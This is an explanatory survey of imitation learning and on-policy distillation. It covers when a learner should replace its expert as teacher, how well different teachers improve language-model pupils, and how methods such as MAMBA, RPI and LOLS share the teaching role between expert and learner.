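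*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four doors. The first door gives a reward of 1 and needs a code, which is always the same. The other three need no code. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives 2, and the other two give −2. A teacher that is told which door gives 2 opens it and scores 2. The pupil isn't told, so it can only learn from this teacher to open one of the three doors at random, which scores (2 − 2 − 2) / 3, or about −0.67, on average. A teacher that entered the code every time would score only 1, but its pupil could memorize the code and score 1 as well.

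In general, the pupil learns the teacher's average action over all the states that look the same to the pupil. Weihs and colleagues prove this for a pupil flexible enough to represent any policy based on what it sees. They call the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy the pupil learns the imitation gap. In a grid-world experiment where they varied how far teachers and pupils could see, pupils did better with teachers whose range of vision was closest to their own.

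The averaging can also stop a pupil from learning to look for information. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes the TigerDoor problem, in which one of two doors gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. Listening reveals the rewarded door but subtracts 0.1 from the total. A pupil could score 0.9 by listening first. But its teacher already knows which door has the reward and never listens, so the pupil learns to pick a door at random and averages 0.5.

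The same problem occurs with robots. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained simulated quadrotors to fly around pillars. The teachers received the distance to every obstacle and succeeded in over 98% of flights. They didn't need the camera, so they often flew without pointing it at the obstacles. The pupils, which had only the camera, succeeded in 5% of flights with behaviour cloning and 8% with DAgger.

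Messikommer and colleagues then penalized the teacher during training whenever its actions differed from what the pupil would do. The new teacher turned the camera in the direction of flight, and its pupil succeeded in 46% of flights. The same set-up without the penalty reached 38%, so much of that gain came from other parts of the method, particularly the network layers that teacher and pupil shared. The effect of the penalty was clearer in a maze where only the teacher could tell the safe path from lava. With the penalty, the teacher gave up the rewards along the path and walked around the maze. Its pupil did the same and reached the goal in every test run.

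A learner can be easier to imitate than its expert, which favours making it the teacher. An expert such as a planning program may use the simulator's exact state, whereas a learner already works from camera images. A pupil with the same camera and network could in principle copy the learner exactly. But this doesn't help if the learner has learned only an average of the expert's actions, as in the example with the doors.

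### A perfect teacher that changes nothing

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove that hidden information can make a teacher useless to its pupil. In their example, the pupil must write a string of T zeros and ones, and a checker accepts the string only if all its digits are the same. The untrained pupil chooses each digit by a fair coin toss. Two of the 2^T possible strings are acceptable, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), about 0.2% for T = 10.

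The proof goes as follows.

1. The pupil writes a complete string, and the teacher sees all of it.
2. The teacher notes the last digit and recommends that digit at every position. Writing by itself, it would produce a string of identical digits and succeed every time.
3. The pupil trains on its own string, one position at a time, and sees only the digits before that position.
4. Those earlier digits give no clue to the last one, because each digit is a separate coin toss. Among all the strings that start the same way, half end in 0 and half end in 1.
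5. The teacher therefore recommends 0 half the time and 1 half the time at every position. The pupil learns this average, which is exactly what it was doing already.

The teacher succeeds 100% of the time, but the pupil stays at 0.2%. Feng and colleagues constructed this case so that the benefit cancels completely, and real teachers will usually help their pupils somewhat. Still, the proof shows that a successful teacher isn't guaranteed to improve its pupil.

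They also give a condition under which teaching does help. Let q(a) be the teacher's average probability for action a, given only what the pupil can see, and let p(a) be the pupil's present probability. Let Q_pupil(a) be the chance of success if the pupil takes action a and then finishes alone. The quantity that matters is

g = Σ_a [q(a) − p(a)] · Q_pupil(a)

If g is positive on average over the states the pupil visits, a small enough step towards the teacher raises the pupil's success rate. In the coin example, q and p are equal everywhere, so g is zero. Suppose instead that the teacher's labels would raise the probability of a good action from 50% to 70%, and that the pupil then succeeds 60% of the time after the good action and 40% after the only alternative. Then g is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04.

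### Margins that are too fine

The formula for g uses the pupil's own chance of success afterwards, while DAgger's factor u assumes the teacher takes over. This difference matters when the pupil can't match the teacher's precision. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates it with a driver who can take either a short, narrow road between two cliffs or a longer, safe one. The expert takes the narrow road because it is faster. The pupil steers less precisely and will eventually fall off that road, but it could manage the safe one.

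Their method, AggreVaTe, improves on DAgger by judging each action by how well the journey goes if the expert finishes it. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally and could even favour driving off the cliff, since after that the expert just goes straight on and is easy to copy. AggreVaTe avoids this mistake but still chooses the narrow road because the expert would do well on it, a limitation Ross and Bagnell acknowledge. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) still lists as an open question whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty when the pupil can't copy the expert exactly. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proposes weighting each of a language model teacher's actions by its advantage when the pupil finishes alone. Measuring that advantage directly would require the pupil to generate new answers after each alternative action.

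*Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that came second of 16 teams in the MetaFine challenge, a 2026 robotics competition. Simulated robot arms had to perform five tasks, the hardest of which was inserting a letter-shaped peg into a slot with about 4 mm of clearance. The teacher was a scripted program that read exact positions from the simulator and almost always succeeded. Each pupil was a small network without memory that received only a camera image, the positions of the robot's joints and a code for the instruction.

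They call a teacher imitable if it meets two conditions. It must take the same action in states that the pupil can't tell apart, and its margins must be larger than the pupil's errors. They traced the pupils' failures to four habits of the teacher:

- The teacher sometimes paused for up to 25 steps to let things settle. A pupil without memory saw a picture that meant "hold", held still, saw the same picture again and never moved on. One network failed all 240 of its attempts, usually while holding a peg that was already in place.
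- Before pressing a switch, the teacher always started 4 cm away from it. The pupil learned to move 4 cm instead of moving until it reached the switch. If it started 10 mm too far away, it missed.
- The teacher always gripped the peg exactly where it intended to. The pupil was a few millimetres off, pressed the peg down beside the slot and had never seen how to correct this.
- The teacher opened its gripper abruptly. The pupil let go slightly too early, and the jolt turned the letter "o" by 12 to 15 degrees, when the limit was 10.

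The remedy was to have the teacher pause for at most three steps, vary its starting distance and grip, and deliberately make some errors to demonstrate the recovery. It also took over from pupils that had gone wrong, which at first caused a new failure. After taking over, the teacher always raised the arm by 2 cm before trying again, but in its ordinary demonstrations it moved straight down. Pupils that had learned both habits hovered 1.5 to 2 cm above the peg, where the two movements cancelled out. Having the teacher resume from the current height, along with another round of takeovers, reduced the number of attempts that never gripped the peg from 88 to 11 out of 480.

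The official score for inserting letters rose from 0.44 to 0.82 with the same network and 32% more data, and eventually reached 0.88. The amount of data doesn't explain all the improvement. One version trained on 6% fewer attempts than its predecessor but solved 61 of 80 test cases, up from 34. Zhang, Liu and colleagues made several changes at once, so the contribution of each is uncertain. The teacher's success rate didn't reveal any of these problems because it was nearly perfect from the start.

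### Something new to learn

A teacher that behaves just like its pupil is the easiest to imitate, but the pupil has nothing to learn from it. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that even a higher-scoring teacher may add nothing beyond what the pupil saw in its own training if their styles are similar. A learner promoted to teacher may likewise have little to add if it and its new pupil trained on the same recordings of the expert.

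Defining what counts as new is harder. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compares a teacher that had extra training with one trained the same way as the pupil. The teacher with extra training improved the pupil even on a set of problems that the teacher couldn't solve, while the other didn't help even on a set where it solved every problem. The first teacher's advantage therefore didn't come from knowing the correct answers to the training problems.

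*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests measuring whether the teacher's token scores separate the pupil's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. In its experiments, the most effective teacher had to be ahead of the pupil but close enough for the pupil to learn from. This teacher was not necessarily the strongest or the easiest to imitate.

### Conditions for promotion

Whether to promote a learner therefore depends on the pupil it will teach. The learner should replace the expert if it meets four conditions:

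1. It chooses better actions than the expert in the states that this pupil visits. Its score covers only the states that it visits itself.
2. It recovers from the pupil's mistakes about as well as the expert does. If it recovers less well, the pupil must slip rarely enough for the learner's higher score to make up for it, which in the delivery example means in fewer than 13% of runs.
3. The pupil can imitate it. Its actions depend on things the pupil can observe, and they still work when the pupil carries them out with its usual errors.
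4. It has something to teach that the pupil doesn't already know, and that knowledge helps when the pupil has to finish the task alone.

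## What happened when researchers changed the teacher?

Several groups tested these conditions on language models in 2026. They trained copies of one pupil by on-policy distillation, each with a different teacher, and compared the pupils' scores. In many of the experiments, one teacher was a descendant of the pupil, a copy of the same model that had been trained further. This resembles promotion, because a former pupil takes over the teaching. But most of these descendants improved through rewards for correct answers, and none had overtaken an expert it learned from.

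### A descendant against stronger models

Ma's programming experiment used 172 problems, each requiring a complete C++ program. The pupil, Qwen3.5-9B, could write up to 98,304 tokens of reasoning before its program but could not run any code. A grader gave each program 0 to 100 points, with partial credit, and scores were averaged over five attempts per problem. The pupil started at 7.10. Its descendant, a copy trained with 124 reinforcement learning updates, scored 14.65. The two rival teachers scored much higher. A model with 27 billion parameters scored 30.42, and Flash, with 125 billion, scored 34.99.

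Every pupil trained for ten updates with the same settings. Ma then repeated the comparison in mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter pupil. One teacher was DeepScaleR, a publicly available, further-trained version of that pupil, and the other was a 32-billion-parameter model. This comparison used 50 updates and 143 competition problems, with 16 answers to each. The table lists every training run separately.

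| Task and starting score | Teacher | Teacher's score | Pupils' scores after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 7.10 points | Descendant | 14.65 | 14.03, 13.61, 13.00 |
| | 27B model | 30.42 | 3.71, 3.65 |
| | Flash | 34.99 | 3.07, 3.40 |
| Mathematics, 47.4% | Descendant | 57.0 | 54.9, 55.6 |
| | 32B model | 77.4 | 47.9, 48.6 |

In programming, the descendant's pupils averaged 13.55, 85% of the way from the starting score to the teacher's. The strong teachers roughly halved the pupil's score. In the first run with each of them, the pupil had already fallen to about 4 points after two updates.

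Within six updates, these pupils' typical reasoning also shrank from around 60,000 tokens to 1,500. Ma's control runs suggest that this shortening did not cause the low scores. In the original set-up, each token's signal included a small share of the signals for all later tokens, which could penalize long answers. When Ma removed that share, the pupil of the 27B model kept reasoning for about 51,000 tokens and still finished 2.56 points below its starting score. Cutting the learning rate to a sixth reduced the damage from Flash but still left its pupil 2.61 points down.

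In another control, Ma checked whether the descendant's pupil had merely become more decisive. Ma had read all the teachers' probabilities at a temperature of 0.8, which sharpens them towards likely tokens, and this alone can raise a score. The pupil gained 1.77 points when its teacher was a frozen copy of itself at that temperature, compared with 6.94 in the matching run with the descendant. When Ma raised the descendant's temperature to 0.98, which removes almost all the sharpening, two pupils still reached 12.70 and 13.88. Most of the gain therefore came from what the descendant had learned.

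In mathematics, the stronger teacher did no harm but barely helped. Its pupils gained 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error, and finished 7.0 points behind the descendant's pupils (95% interval 4.9 to 9.2). Ma had recorded the expected order before training, which makes this result more convincing than the programming one. However, only three of the eight recorded predictions came true, and the three about the length of the pupil's reasoning were all wrong.

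Some of the 7.0 points in the mathematics result may also reflect the choice of training problems, which came from the set used to train DeepScaleR with reinforcement learning. Li, Zuo and colleagues found, with a different pair of models, that a pupil did better after distillation on problems from its teacher's own training than on an equally large set of other mathematics problems.

### The wrong teacher for an improved model

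Li and colleagues paired the same 1.5-billion-parameter pupil with another of its descendants, JustRL. Their result in the normal direction agrees with Ma's. With JustRL as its teacher, the pupil closed more than 80% of the gap between them. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the pupil's own family produced no improvement, even though it scored slightly higher than JustRL.

The researchers then reversed the roles, a design they call reverse distillation. JustRL became the pupil, and its earlier version, from before reinforcement learning, became the teacher. JustRL's score fell almost exactly to where it had been before reinforcement learning.

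The training signal explains the loss. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the probability of a useful token from 20% to 40%. Whenever the improved model writes that token, the earlier version returns a signal of log(0.2/0.4), or about −0.7, and the update makes the token less likely. This continues until the model behaves as it did before, because the signal contains no information about whether the answer was right.

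The 7-billion-parameter teacher also erased what JustRL had learned, even though it scored slightly higher than JustRL on the benchmarks. JustRL's performance fell to the same level, along an almost identical training curve. Li and colleagues conclude that the two older models, despite their different sizes, assign nearly the same probabilities to the tokens JustRL generates.

Two other groups saw similar losses. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with JustRL and its earlier version. JustRL's score fell towards the earlier version's score even when training covered only the start of each answer.

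Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, started with a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 18.9% on seven mathematics and science benchmarks. They used reinforcement learning to raise one copy to 38.5%, then trained both that copy and the original with a 14-billion-parameter teacher that scored 42.1%. The original rose to 29.2%, while the improved copy fell to 28.4%. The teacher seems to have determined their final scores, since the two models started almost 20 points apart and finished within a point of each other.

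This loss came from keeping the old teacher after the learner had improved by other means. It doesn't show that further training from an expert always does harm. In every case, training scored the learner's tokens by how closely they matched what the teacher tended to produce, and it included no reward for correct answers, which could have helped preserve the new skills.

### Where more strength hurt and where it helped

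*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* compared four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been through general pretraining. Two teachers were the standard releases with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the other two were the same models after reinforcement learning. The 4B model with reinforcement learning was the strongest, averaging 65.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, but it produced the worst student. The best student came from the 1.7B model with reinforcement learning, which itself averaged 50.2%.

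The ranking of the teachers is better established than the size of the difference between them. In the training curves, the strongest teacher's pupil stays near 2% on the AIME 2025 competition problems, but in the final results it scores 9.4%, or 13.5% when the researchers capped extreme token signals. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the pupils of the two improved teachers scored 26.7% and 28.1%, a gap of only 1.4 points.

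The ranking of the teachers also reversed when the pupil changed. This time the pupil was the standard 1.7B release, and the improved 1.7B model was its direct descendant. Taught by that descendant, the pupil's average score on four competitions rose from 8.7% to 33.4%, matching its teacher's. Taught by the improved 4B model, it averaged 34.4%, almost 20 points below that teacher. A pupil with more training could evidently make some use of the stronger teacher. This result runs against Ma's, since a stronger relative taught slightly better than the pupil's own descendant.

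Acikgoz and colleagues found both effects of teacher strength in one set of experiments. When they replaced an 8B teacher with a 32B one, the 4B pupil's average score over three runs dropped from 32.7% to 29.3%. They tested three pupils with three sizes of teacher, and none of the pupils did best with the largest.

Reinforcement learning raised the 14B teacher's score from 42.1% to about 57%. It also raised the best scores of the teacher's pupils from 33.6% to between 38.5% and 43.7%, depending on how long the teacher had trained. As a control, training the teacher on its own correct solutions instead left its score almost unchanged, and its pupils peaked at 33.4% to 34.9%.

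A higher score did help when it came from further training of the same teacher. The 14B teacher was not derived from the 4B pupil, so a useful teacher can come from outside the pupil's own line. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* reports similar cases. A 4B model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a 1.7B pupil's score by 15.3 points, while the same model without that training raised it by 0.5.

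In that study, the 1.5B pupil that Ma and Li's group also used gained 8.1 points from JustRL and 0.2 from the 7B model in the same family. Nearly all the successful teachers in these experiments were trained with reinforcement learning, so the effect of that training is hard to separate from the effect of being descended from the pupil.

### A trained copy teaches a fresh copy

A descendant can also come from training without a reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation*, build one in two stages:

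1. They make two copies of the starting model. One copy stays fixed, reads the worked solution to each problem and scores the other copy's answers. The copy in training sees only the problem. After 100 training steps they stop and freeze it.
2. They take a fresh copy of the starting model and train it for another 100 steps with the trained copy as its teacher. Neither model sees the solutions now.

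In mathematics, the fresh copy ended up more accurate than its teacher at all three model sizes. The figures are average percentage accuracy on 90 competition problems, with 12 answers to each.

| Model | Starting model | Trained copy (teacher) | Fresh copy (pupil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.06 | 19.63 | 23.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.70 | 20.19 | 22.04 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 7.31 | 12.31 | 13.15 |

The gains were uneven. The 4B pupil improved on two competitions, but its score on the third fell from 11.94% to 11.39%. In programming, the 4B pupil's score rose from 44.4% to 46.5%, while the 8B pupil's barely changed (48.7% to 48.8%).

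The reset matters because continuing the first stage for too long lowers accuracy. When Wu and colleagues continued it, the 4B model peaked at 22.2% after 140 steps and fell to 9.1% after 200. Two stages of 100 steps each reached 23.2% in the same kind of evaluation. The trained copy also taught better without the solutions. When the researchers gave it the solutions again in the second stage, its pupil's accuracy fell to 12.2%, which the imitation gap would explain.

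A perfect copy would only have matched its teacher, so the fresh copy must have done better than its teacher because it copied imperfectly. It may have learned the useful changes before the harmful ones, but the experiments don't establish this.

One of their follow-up tests comes close to having a learner take over as the teacher. Wu and colleagues used the successful pupil, by then the best model available, to teach another fresh copy. It was a worse teacher than the model it had outscored, although both came from the same starting model. In an evaluation with six answers per problem, the first teacher scored 19.4% and its pupil scored 23.2%. When that pupil became the teacher, its own pupil scored only 19.4%.

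*Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026) similarly trains a model further, then restores the earlier version and uses the later version to teach it. Unlike the trained copy in Wu and colleagues' second stage, the later version keeps its access to extra information, and it also writes the example solutions on which its feedback is based.

### Measurements that might predict a good teacher

Training a pupil with every candidate teacher takes a lot of compute, so these groups also looked for measurements that could identify the best teacher before training. The teacher's score is a poor predictor. Across the ten teacher-pupil pairs in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, the rank correlation between the teacher's score and the pupil's gain was −0.01.

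Ma has the starting pupil write some answers, then averages the log probability that each candidate teacher gives to the pupil's reasoning tokens. Subtracting the pupil's own log probabilities keeps the candidates in the same order and gives the average of the training signal d_t. In programming, this average was −0.021 for the descendant and about −0.12 for the two stronger models. On a geometric average, the descendant therefore gave each token 98% of the probability the pupil had given it, and the others gave less than 89%. In mathematics, the average was −0.022 for the descendant and −0.067 for the 32B model. The better teacher had the higher average in both subjects, though Ma noticed the pattern in programming only after the results were in.

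Ma's rule amounts to choosing the teacher with the smallest reverse KL divergence, because the average of d_t is minus that divergence. Taken alone, the rule would always select the pupil itself, whose average is exactly zero and which has nothing to teach itself. The rule also conflicts with Acikgoz and colleagues' results. For two of their three pupils, the teacher with the smallest divergence was the 32B model, which gave both pupils their lowest scores.

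Li and colleagues measure token overlap by listing the 16 tokens that each model ranks as most likely at every position and counting how many appear on both lists. If 12 do, the overlap is 75%. In successful runs, the overlap rose from about 72% to 91%, and training only on the shared tokens worked nearly as well as using all 16. However, the initial overlap did not reliably predict how much a pupil would learn. Of two 4B teachers, a 1.7B pupil learned more from the one with greater initial overlap, but JustRL taught successfully despite starting with less overlap than the 7B model from which the pupil learned nothing.

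**Informativeness.** *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* asks whether the teacher prefers the tokens in correct answers. For each of the pupil's answers, the researchers average d_t over all the tokens. Informativeness is then

I = (average for correct answers) − (average for wrong answers)

If the averages are −0.05 for correct answers and −0.12 for wrong ones, I is 0.07, and the teacher on average pushes the pupil towards correct answers. A negative I means that the teacher favours wrong answers.

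In the experiment with four teachers, the measure *I* stayed negative for the strongest teacher. It stayed close to zero for the two standard releases, whose pupils improved quickly and then levelled off. For the best teacher, *I* began below zero and became positive during training. A check of *I* before training would therefore have counted against the best teacher as well as the worst.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison between JustRL and the unhelpful 7B model. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher average signal than a randomly chosen wrong one. It did 73% of the time with JustRL and 75% with the 7B model, so the teacher that failed was no less informative by this measure. One explanation they offer, but did not test, is that the 7B model's signals at different tokens pull in different directions and partly cancel.

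Before training begins, Acikgoz and colleagues measure the reinforceable fraction, which is the share of the pupil's tokens that receive a positive signal. The teacher with the largest fraction produced the best result for two of their three pupils.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* compares where the teacher and pupil are uncertain. The researchers record both models' entropy at every token of the pupil's answers. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token and is zero when the model is certain. They then compute the correlation between the two sequences of entropy values. A correlation near 1 means that the teacher and pupil are uncertain in the same places.

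The lower the correlation before training, the more the pupil gained. This was the only measure in the comparison that ranked all five teachers correctly for each of two pupils. Here the teacher that differs more from the pupil is the better one. This result and Ma's can both be true because a teacher could fail in two ways, and the two groups compared different kinds of failure. Ma's losing teachers gave the pupil's text much lower probability than the descendant did, while several of the losing teachers in the other study had nearly the same pattern as the pupil and left it little to learn.

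| Measurement | Where it pointed to the better teacher | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own score | Ma: descendant over the pupil itself | Ma: descendant against stronger models |
| Mean log probability | Ma: programming and mathematics | Acikgoz and colleagues: two of three pupils |
| Token overlap | Li and colleagues: two 4B teachers | Li and colleagues: JustRL against the 7B model |
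| Informativeness | *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*: during training | the same study before training; Li and colleagues |
| Reinforceable fraction | Acikgoz and colleagues: two of three pupils | Acikgoz and colleagues: the third pupil |
| Uncertainty pattern | *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*: both pupils | no failure yet, but only ten pairs |

None of these measurements is ready to replace a trial run. Researchers have tested the most successful one only in mathematics, with student models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

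### Closeness, descent and long tasks

The best-supported conclusion is that an improved descendant can pass most of its improvement back to the model it came from. Ma found this in programming and mathematics, and Li's group, Zhang's group and *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* found it with JustRL. It is less clear whether this works because the two models are close. Both of Ma's successful teachers were close to their pupils, but they were also descendants, and one had practised on the training problems.

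When Ma used the programming descendant to teach two other pupils, both scored lower. One was the same 9B model after it had been trained on Flash's example solutions. Its average score fell by 1.28 points, which could be chance, but its average counting only the best program for each problem fell by 8.78. The other pupil had been trained on the strong teachers' examples straight after pretraining, and it lost 3.27 points.

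The average signal was −0.096 for the first of these pupils and −0.344 for the second, compared with −0.021 for the original one. We would expect these failures if closeness matters. But the earlier training also changed the pupils in other ways, and the first pupil did not do better with the closer teacher. Its average score rose by 0.48 points under Flash, which was further away (−0.129), though that rise could also be chance. The second pupil lost 3.08 points under Flash, about as many as under the descendant. A model that descends from the learner's starting point may be a poor teacher even for another version of the same model, let alone for an unrelated one.

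To separate the effect of closeness from that of descent, Ma proposes finding an independently trained teacher with the same score and average signal as the descendant. If closeness is what matters, this teacher should teach equally well. Training a pupil with an earlier checkpoint of the descendant would test how closeness trades off against skill, because after 40 updates the descendant was even closer to the pupil (−0.003) but scored only 12.13. Neither experiment has results yet.

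*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* comes closest to testing a cause directly. The researchers built an artificial teacher from a copy of the 1.5B pupil. At every token, they adjusted the copy's temperature until its uncertainty matched JustRL's, which left its ranking of the tokens unchanged. An unaltered copy would have taught the pupil nothing. The altered one raised the pupil's score by 2.2 points in 100 steps, compared with 4.8 for the real JustRL. Matching the teacher's uncertainty at each token is therefore useful on its own, and much of the remaining benefit probably comes from how the teacher ranks the tokens.

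Long tasks are another gap. Ma's pupils wrote tens of thousands of tokens, but each attempt was a single piece of text with no actions in between. Li and colleagues found that distillation with JustRL worked best when they limited training answers to about 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages, starting at the ends of the answers. The teacher was also less able to rescue an answer when it took over later. Its lead over the pupil shrank from 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens to 2 points after 16,000. Zhang, Chai and colleagues trained pupils on one tenth of each answer at a time and found that training on the last parts could push the score below its starting point.

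None of these experiments tests whether a learner that has outperformed the expert it copied teaches a new learner better than that expert does.

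## Can expert and learner share the role?

The expert and the learner can share the teaching role. In the delivery example, the best pupil took its labels from the learner on the route and from the expert off it. It is hard to tell which of the two is better in which situations. Most methods that divide the role estimate this from measured rewards, so they are not pure imitation learning.

### Choosing a teacher state by state

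Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement from Multiple Experts*, consider a learner with several experts, none of which is best in every state. Let V_k(s) be the average reward still to come if expert k acts from state s onwards. They start from a simple rule, which is to follow the expert with the highest V_k(s) in each state. They prove that following this rule does at least as well as every expert from any starting state.

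The rule can still miss the best way to divide the task between experts, because V_k(s) is calculated as if expert k will finish the whole task. For example, a robot with two experts, A and B, might have to pick up a parcel and then deliver it.

| Expert | Picks up the parcel | Delivers a parcel it holds | Value before pick-up | Value after pick-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 0.54 | 0.90 |
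| B | 90% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The rule chooses A in both states and succeeds 54% of the time. Letting B pick up the parcel and A deliver it would succeed 81% of the time. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, MAMBA, can find this combination because it scores each action by the best value available in the next state. B's way of picking up the parcel then scores 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, and A's scores 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54.

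Looking ahead can do worse than the simple rule. In a small decision tree from Cheng and colleagues, one expert always turns left, the other always turns right, and each earns 1/2. The simple rule switches twice and earns the full reward of 1, while the look-ahead version earns 3/4.

In practice nobody knows the experts' values, so MAMBA has to learn them. The learner acts until a random moment, then a randomly chosen expert finishes the run, and MAMBA records the reward. It trains a network on these records to predict each expert's value. In a simulated pole-balancing task, the best of eight partly trained experts scored below 90, but the learner reached the optimum of 1000. Adding experts strictly weaker than the existing ones kept improving the result.

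MAMBA's candidates are all experts, so even a learner that has overtaken every one of them in some state still trains against the best of their values. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, add the current learner to the list. With one expert E and a learner L, their method, Robust Policy Improvement (RPI), uses the baseline

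f(s) = max{V_E(s), V_L(s)}

and credits each action with the reward it earns plus the value of f in the next state, minus the value of f in the present one. Where the expert is ahead, this pushes the learner towards states from which the expert would do well. Where the learner is ahead, the update becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner therefore replaces the expert in one state at a time, and the expert can regain a state if the estimates change.

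RPI keeps improving because it looks one step ahead and uses the measured reward. If the learner only copied the best candidate, adding it to the candidates would be pointless, because it would not change wherever it was already the best. DAgger stops improving for the same reason when the teacher and learner agree.

On eight simulated control tasks with three experts each, RPI scored higher than MAMBA, plain reinforcement learning and three other methods. On one task, it scored 645 with all three experts and below 600 with any one of them.

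### When the value estimates are wrong

Taking the maximum of the estimated success rates favours whichever candidate the program overrates. The delivery learner succeeds only 10% of the time when it is off its route. If the program estimates this rate at 80%, it will choose the learner over the expert, whose true rate is 75%. Such an error is most likely off the route, because the learner seldom goes there and so provides few examples of what happens when it does.

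Systematic error lowers Cheng and colleagues' guarantee however long training lasts, while the effect of random noise in the training signal shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. More experts also mean more values to learn. In a harder task with a double pendulum, MAMBA improved more slowly once it had more than four experts.

RPI trains five value networks for the learner and each expert, and uses the spread of their predictions, σ, as a measure of uncertainty. When choosing who should finish a trial run, it adds σ to an expert's estimated value and subtracts σ from the learner's. If the expert's value is 0.60 with σ = 0.15 and the learner's is 0.70 with σ = 0.10, the comparison is 0.75 against 0.60. The expert finishes the run even though the learner has the higher estimated value, and the result makes the expert's estimate more accurate.

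During training, if the best candidate's σ exceeds a threshold, RPI ignores that candidate and uses the learner's own value instead. An uncertain expert therefore gets more trial runs but has less influence on what the learner learns. Liu and colleagues compared this with a version that chose who finished the run by the average prediction alone, and the version using σ scored 40% higher overall. The protection is only partial, because five networks trained on the same few runs can make the same wrong prediction.

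### Letting both finish the trial runs

An earlier approach avoids estimating whether the expert or the learner is better in each state. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) introduces LOLS, an algorithm that trains programs for tasks such as parsing, where the program decides which word each word in a sentence depends on.

1. The learner starts the task and acts up to some step.
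2. The program tries every possible action at that step.
3. After each one, the expert finishes the task with probability β, and otherwise the learner finishes it.
4. The learner trains to prefer the actions that led to the best results.

With β = 1, LOLS is almost the same as AggreVaTe, which rates every action as if the expert will finish. With β = 0, the expert contributes nothing. For values in between, an action has to work out reasonably well whether the expert or the learner finishes.

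Written in terms of scores, the guarantee is

β · [J(E) − J(L)] + (1 − β) · G ≤ T · δ

Here J(L) is the average score of the learner's versions from all rounds, and δ is the training error per step. G measures how much room for improvement is left. It is the sum, over all steps, of what the learner would gain by changing its decision at that step alone.

With a poor expert, the first term can be negative, which allows a larger G. Suppose β = 0.5 and T·δ = 2 points. If the learner only matches the expert, G is at most 4. If it beats the expert by 10 points, G can be as high as 14. So the learner either ends up close to the expert with little to gain from single changes, or it has already beaten the expert by a clear margin, though beating a very bad expert may not mean much. More data does not always bring δ to zero, because the best action may depend on whether the expert or the learner finishes.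 Chang and colleagues also constructed a worst case in which the number of updates needed to reach a policy that no single change can improve is exponential in T.

Their parsing results are more encouraging than the worst case. The table shows the percentage of words that the trained parser attached correctly, with β = 0.5 for the shared runs.

| Quality of the expert | Expert finishes | Shared | Learner finishes |
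|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Mediocre | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Picks any legal action | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

When the expert and learner shared the role, performance dropped very little if the expert was optimal and rose by 13.6 points if the expert was useless. The drop was larger in labeling words by part of speech, where accuracy with an optimal expert fell from 95.6% to 94.1%.

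Two later methods use a single switch instead. *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (2018) calls LOLS impractical because the program must be able to return to the same state and try again. Its own method, LOKI, imitates the expert first and then switches to reinforcement learning. A language model can easily return to an earlier state by continuing from the same text, but *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) also drops the mixture, because of theoretical problems with blending the two signals. It trains with a version of AggreVaTe for a number of rounds chosen in advance, then switches to a form of reinforcement learning in which the expert no longer finishes the learner's texts but still writes some of the openings.

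### Taking turns, at a price

*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that learns when to withdraw the expert. The method divides each training run into blocks of 100 steps. At the start of each block, a random draw gives control to the expert with probability λ and to the learner otherwise. The learner trains by reinforcement learning on its own blocks and by imitation on the expert's.

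The program rates a block by its advantage, which is

(reward during the block) + V(state at its end) − V(state at its start)

where V is the estimated value under the current mixture of expert and learner. Leaving out discounting and constant factors, each update then changes λ in proportion to

(expert's average block advantage) − (learner's average block advantage) − price

The comparison is fair because the draw doesn't depend on the state, so both policies start their blocks from the same mix of situations. With a required lead of 0.05, λ rises if the expert averages 0.20 and the learner −0.10, since the expert leads by 0.30. Once the averages are 0.02 and 0.00, the expert leads by only 0.02 and λ falls. When λ reaches zero, the learner trains alone.

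Without the penalty on expert control, λ would stop changing as soon as the learner matched the expert. In tests with the penalty set to zero, the expert kept some control to the end in 13 of 25 tasks. With a penalty ten times the default, the expert was removed after an average of 0.6 million steps, too early to be of much use. Block length also matters. The effect of one action depends mostly on the actions after it, so single steps are a poor test of which policy is better, while very long blocks give too few comparisons.

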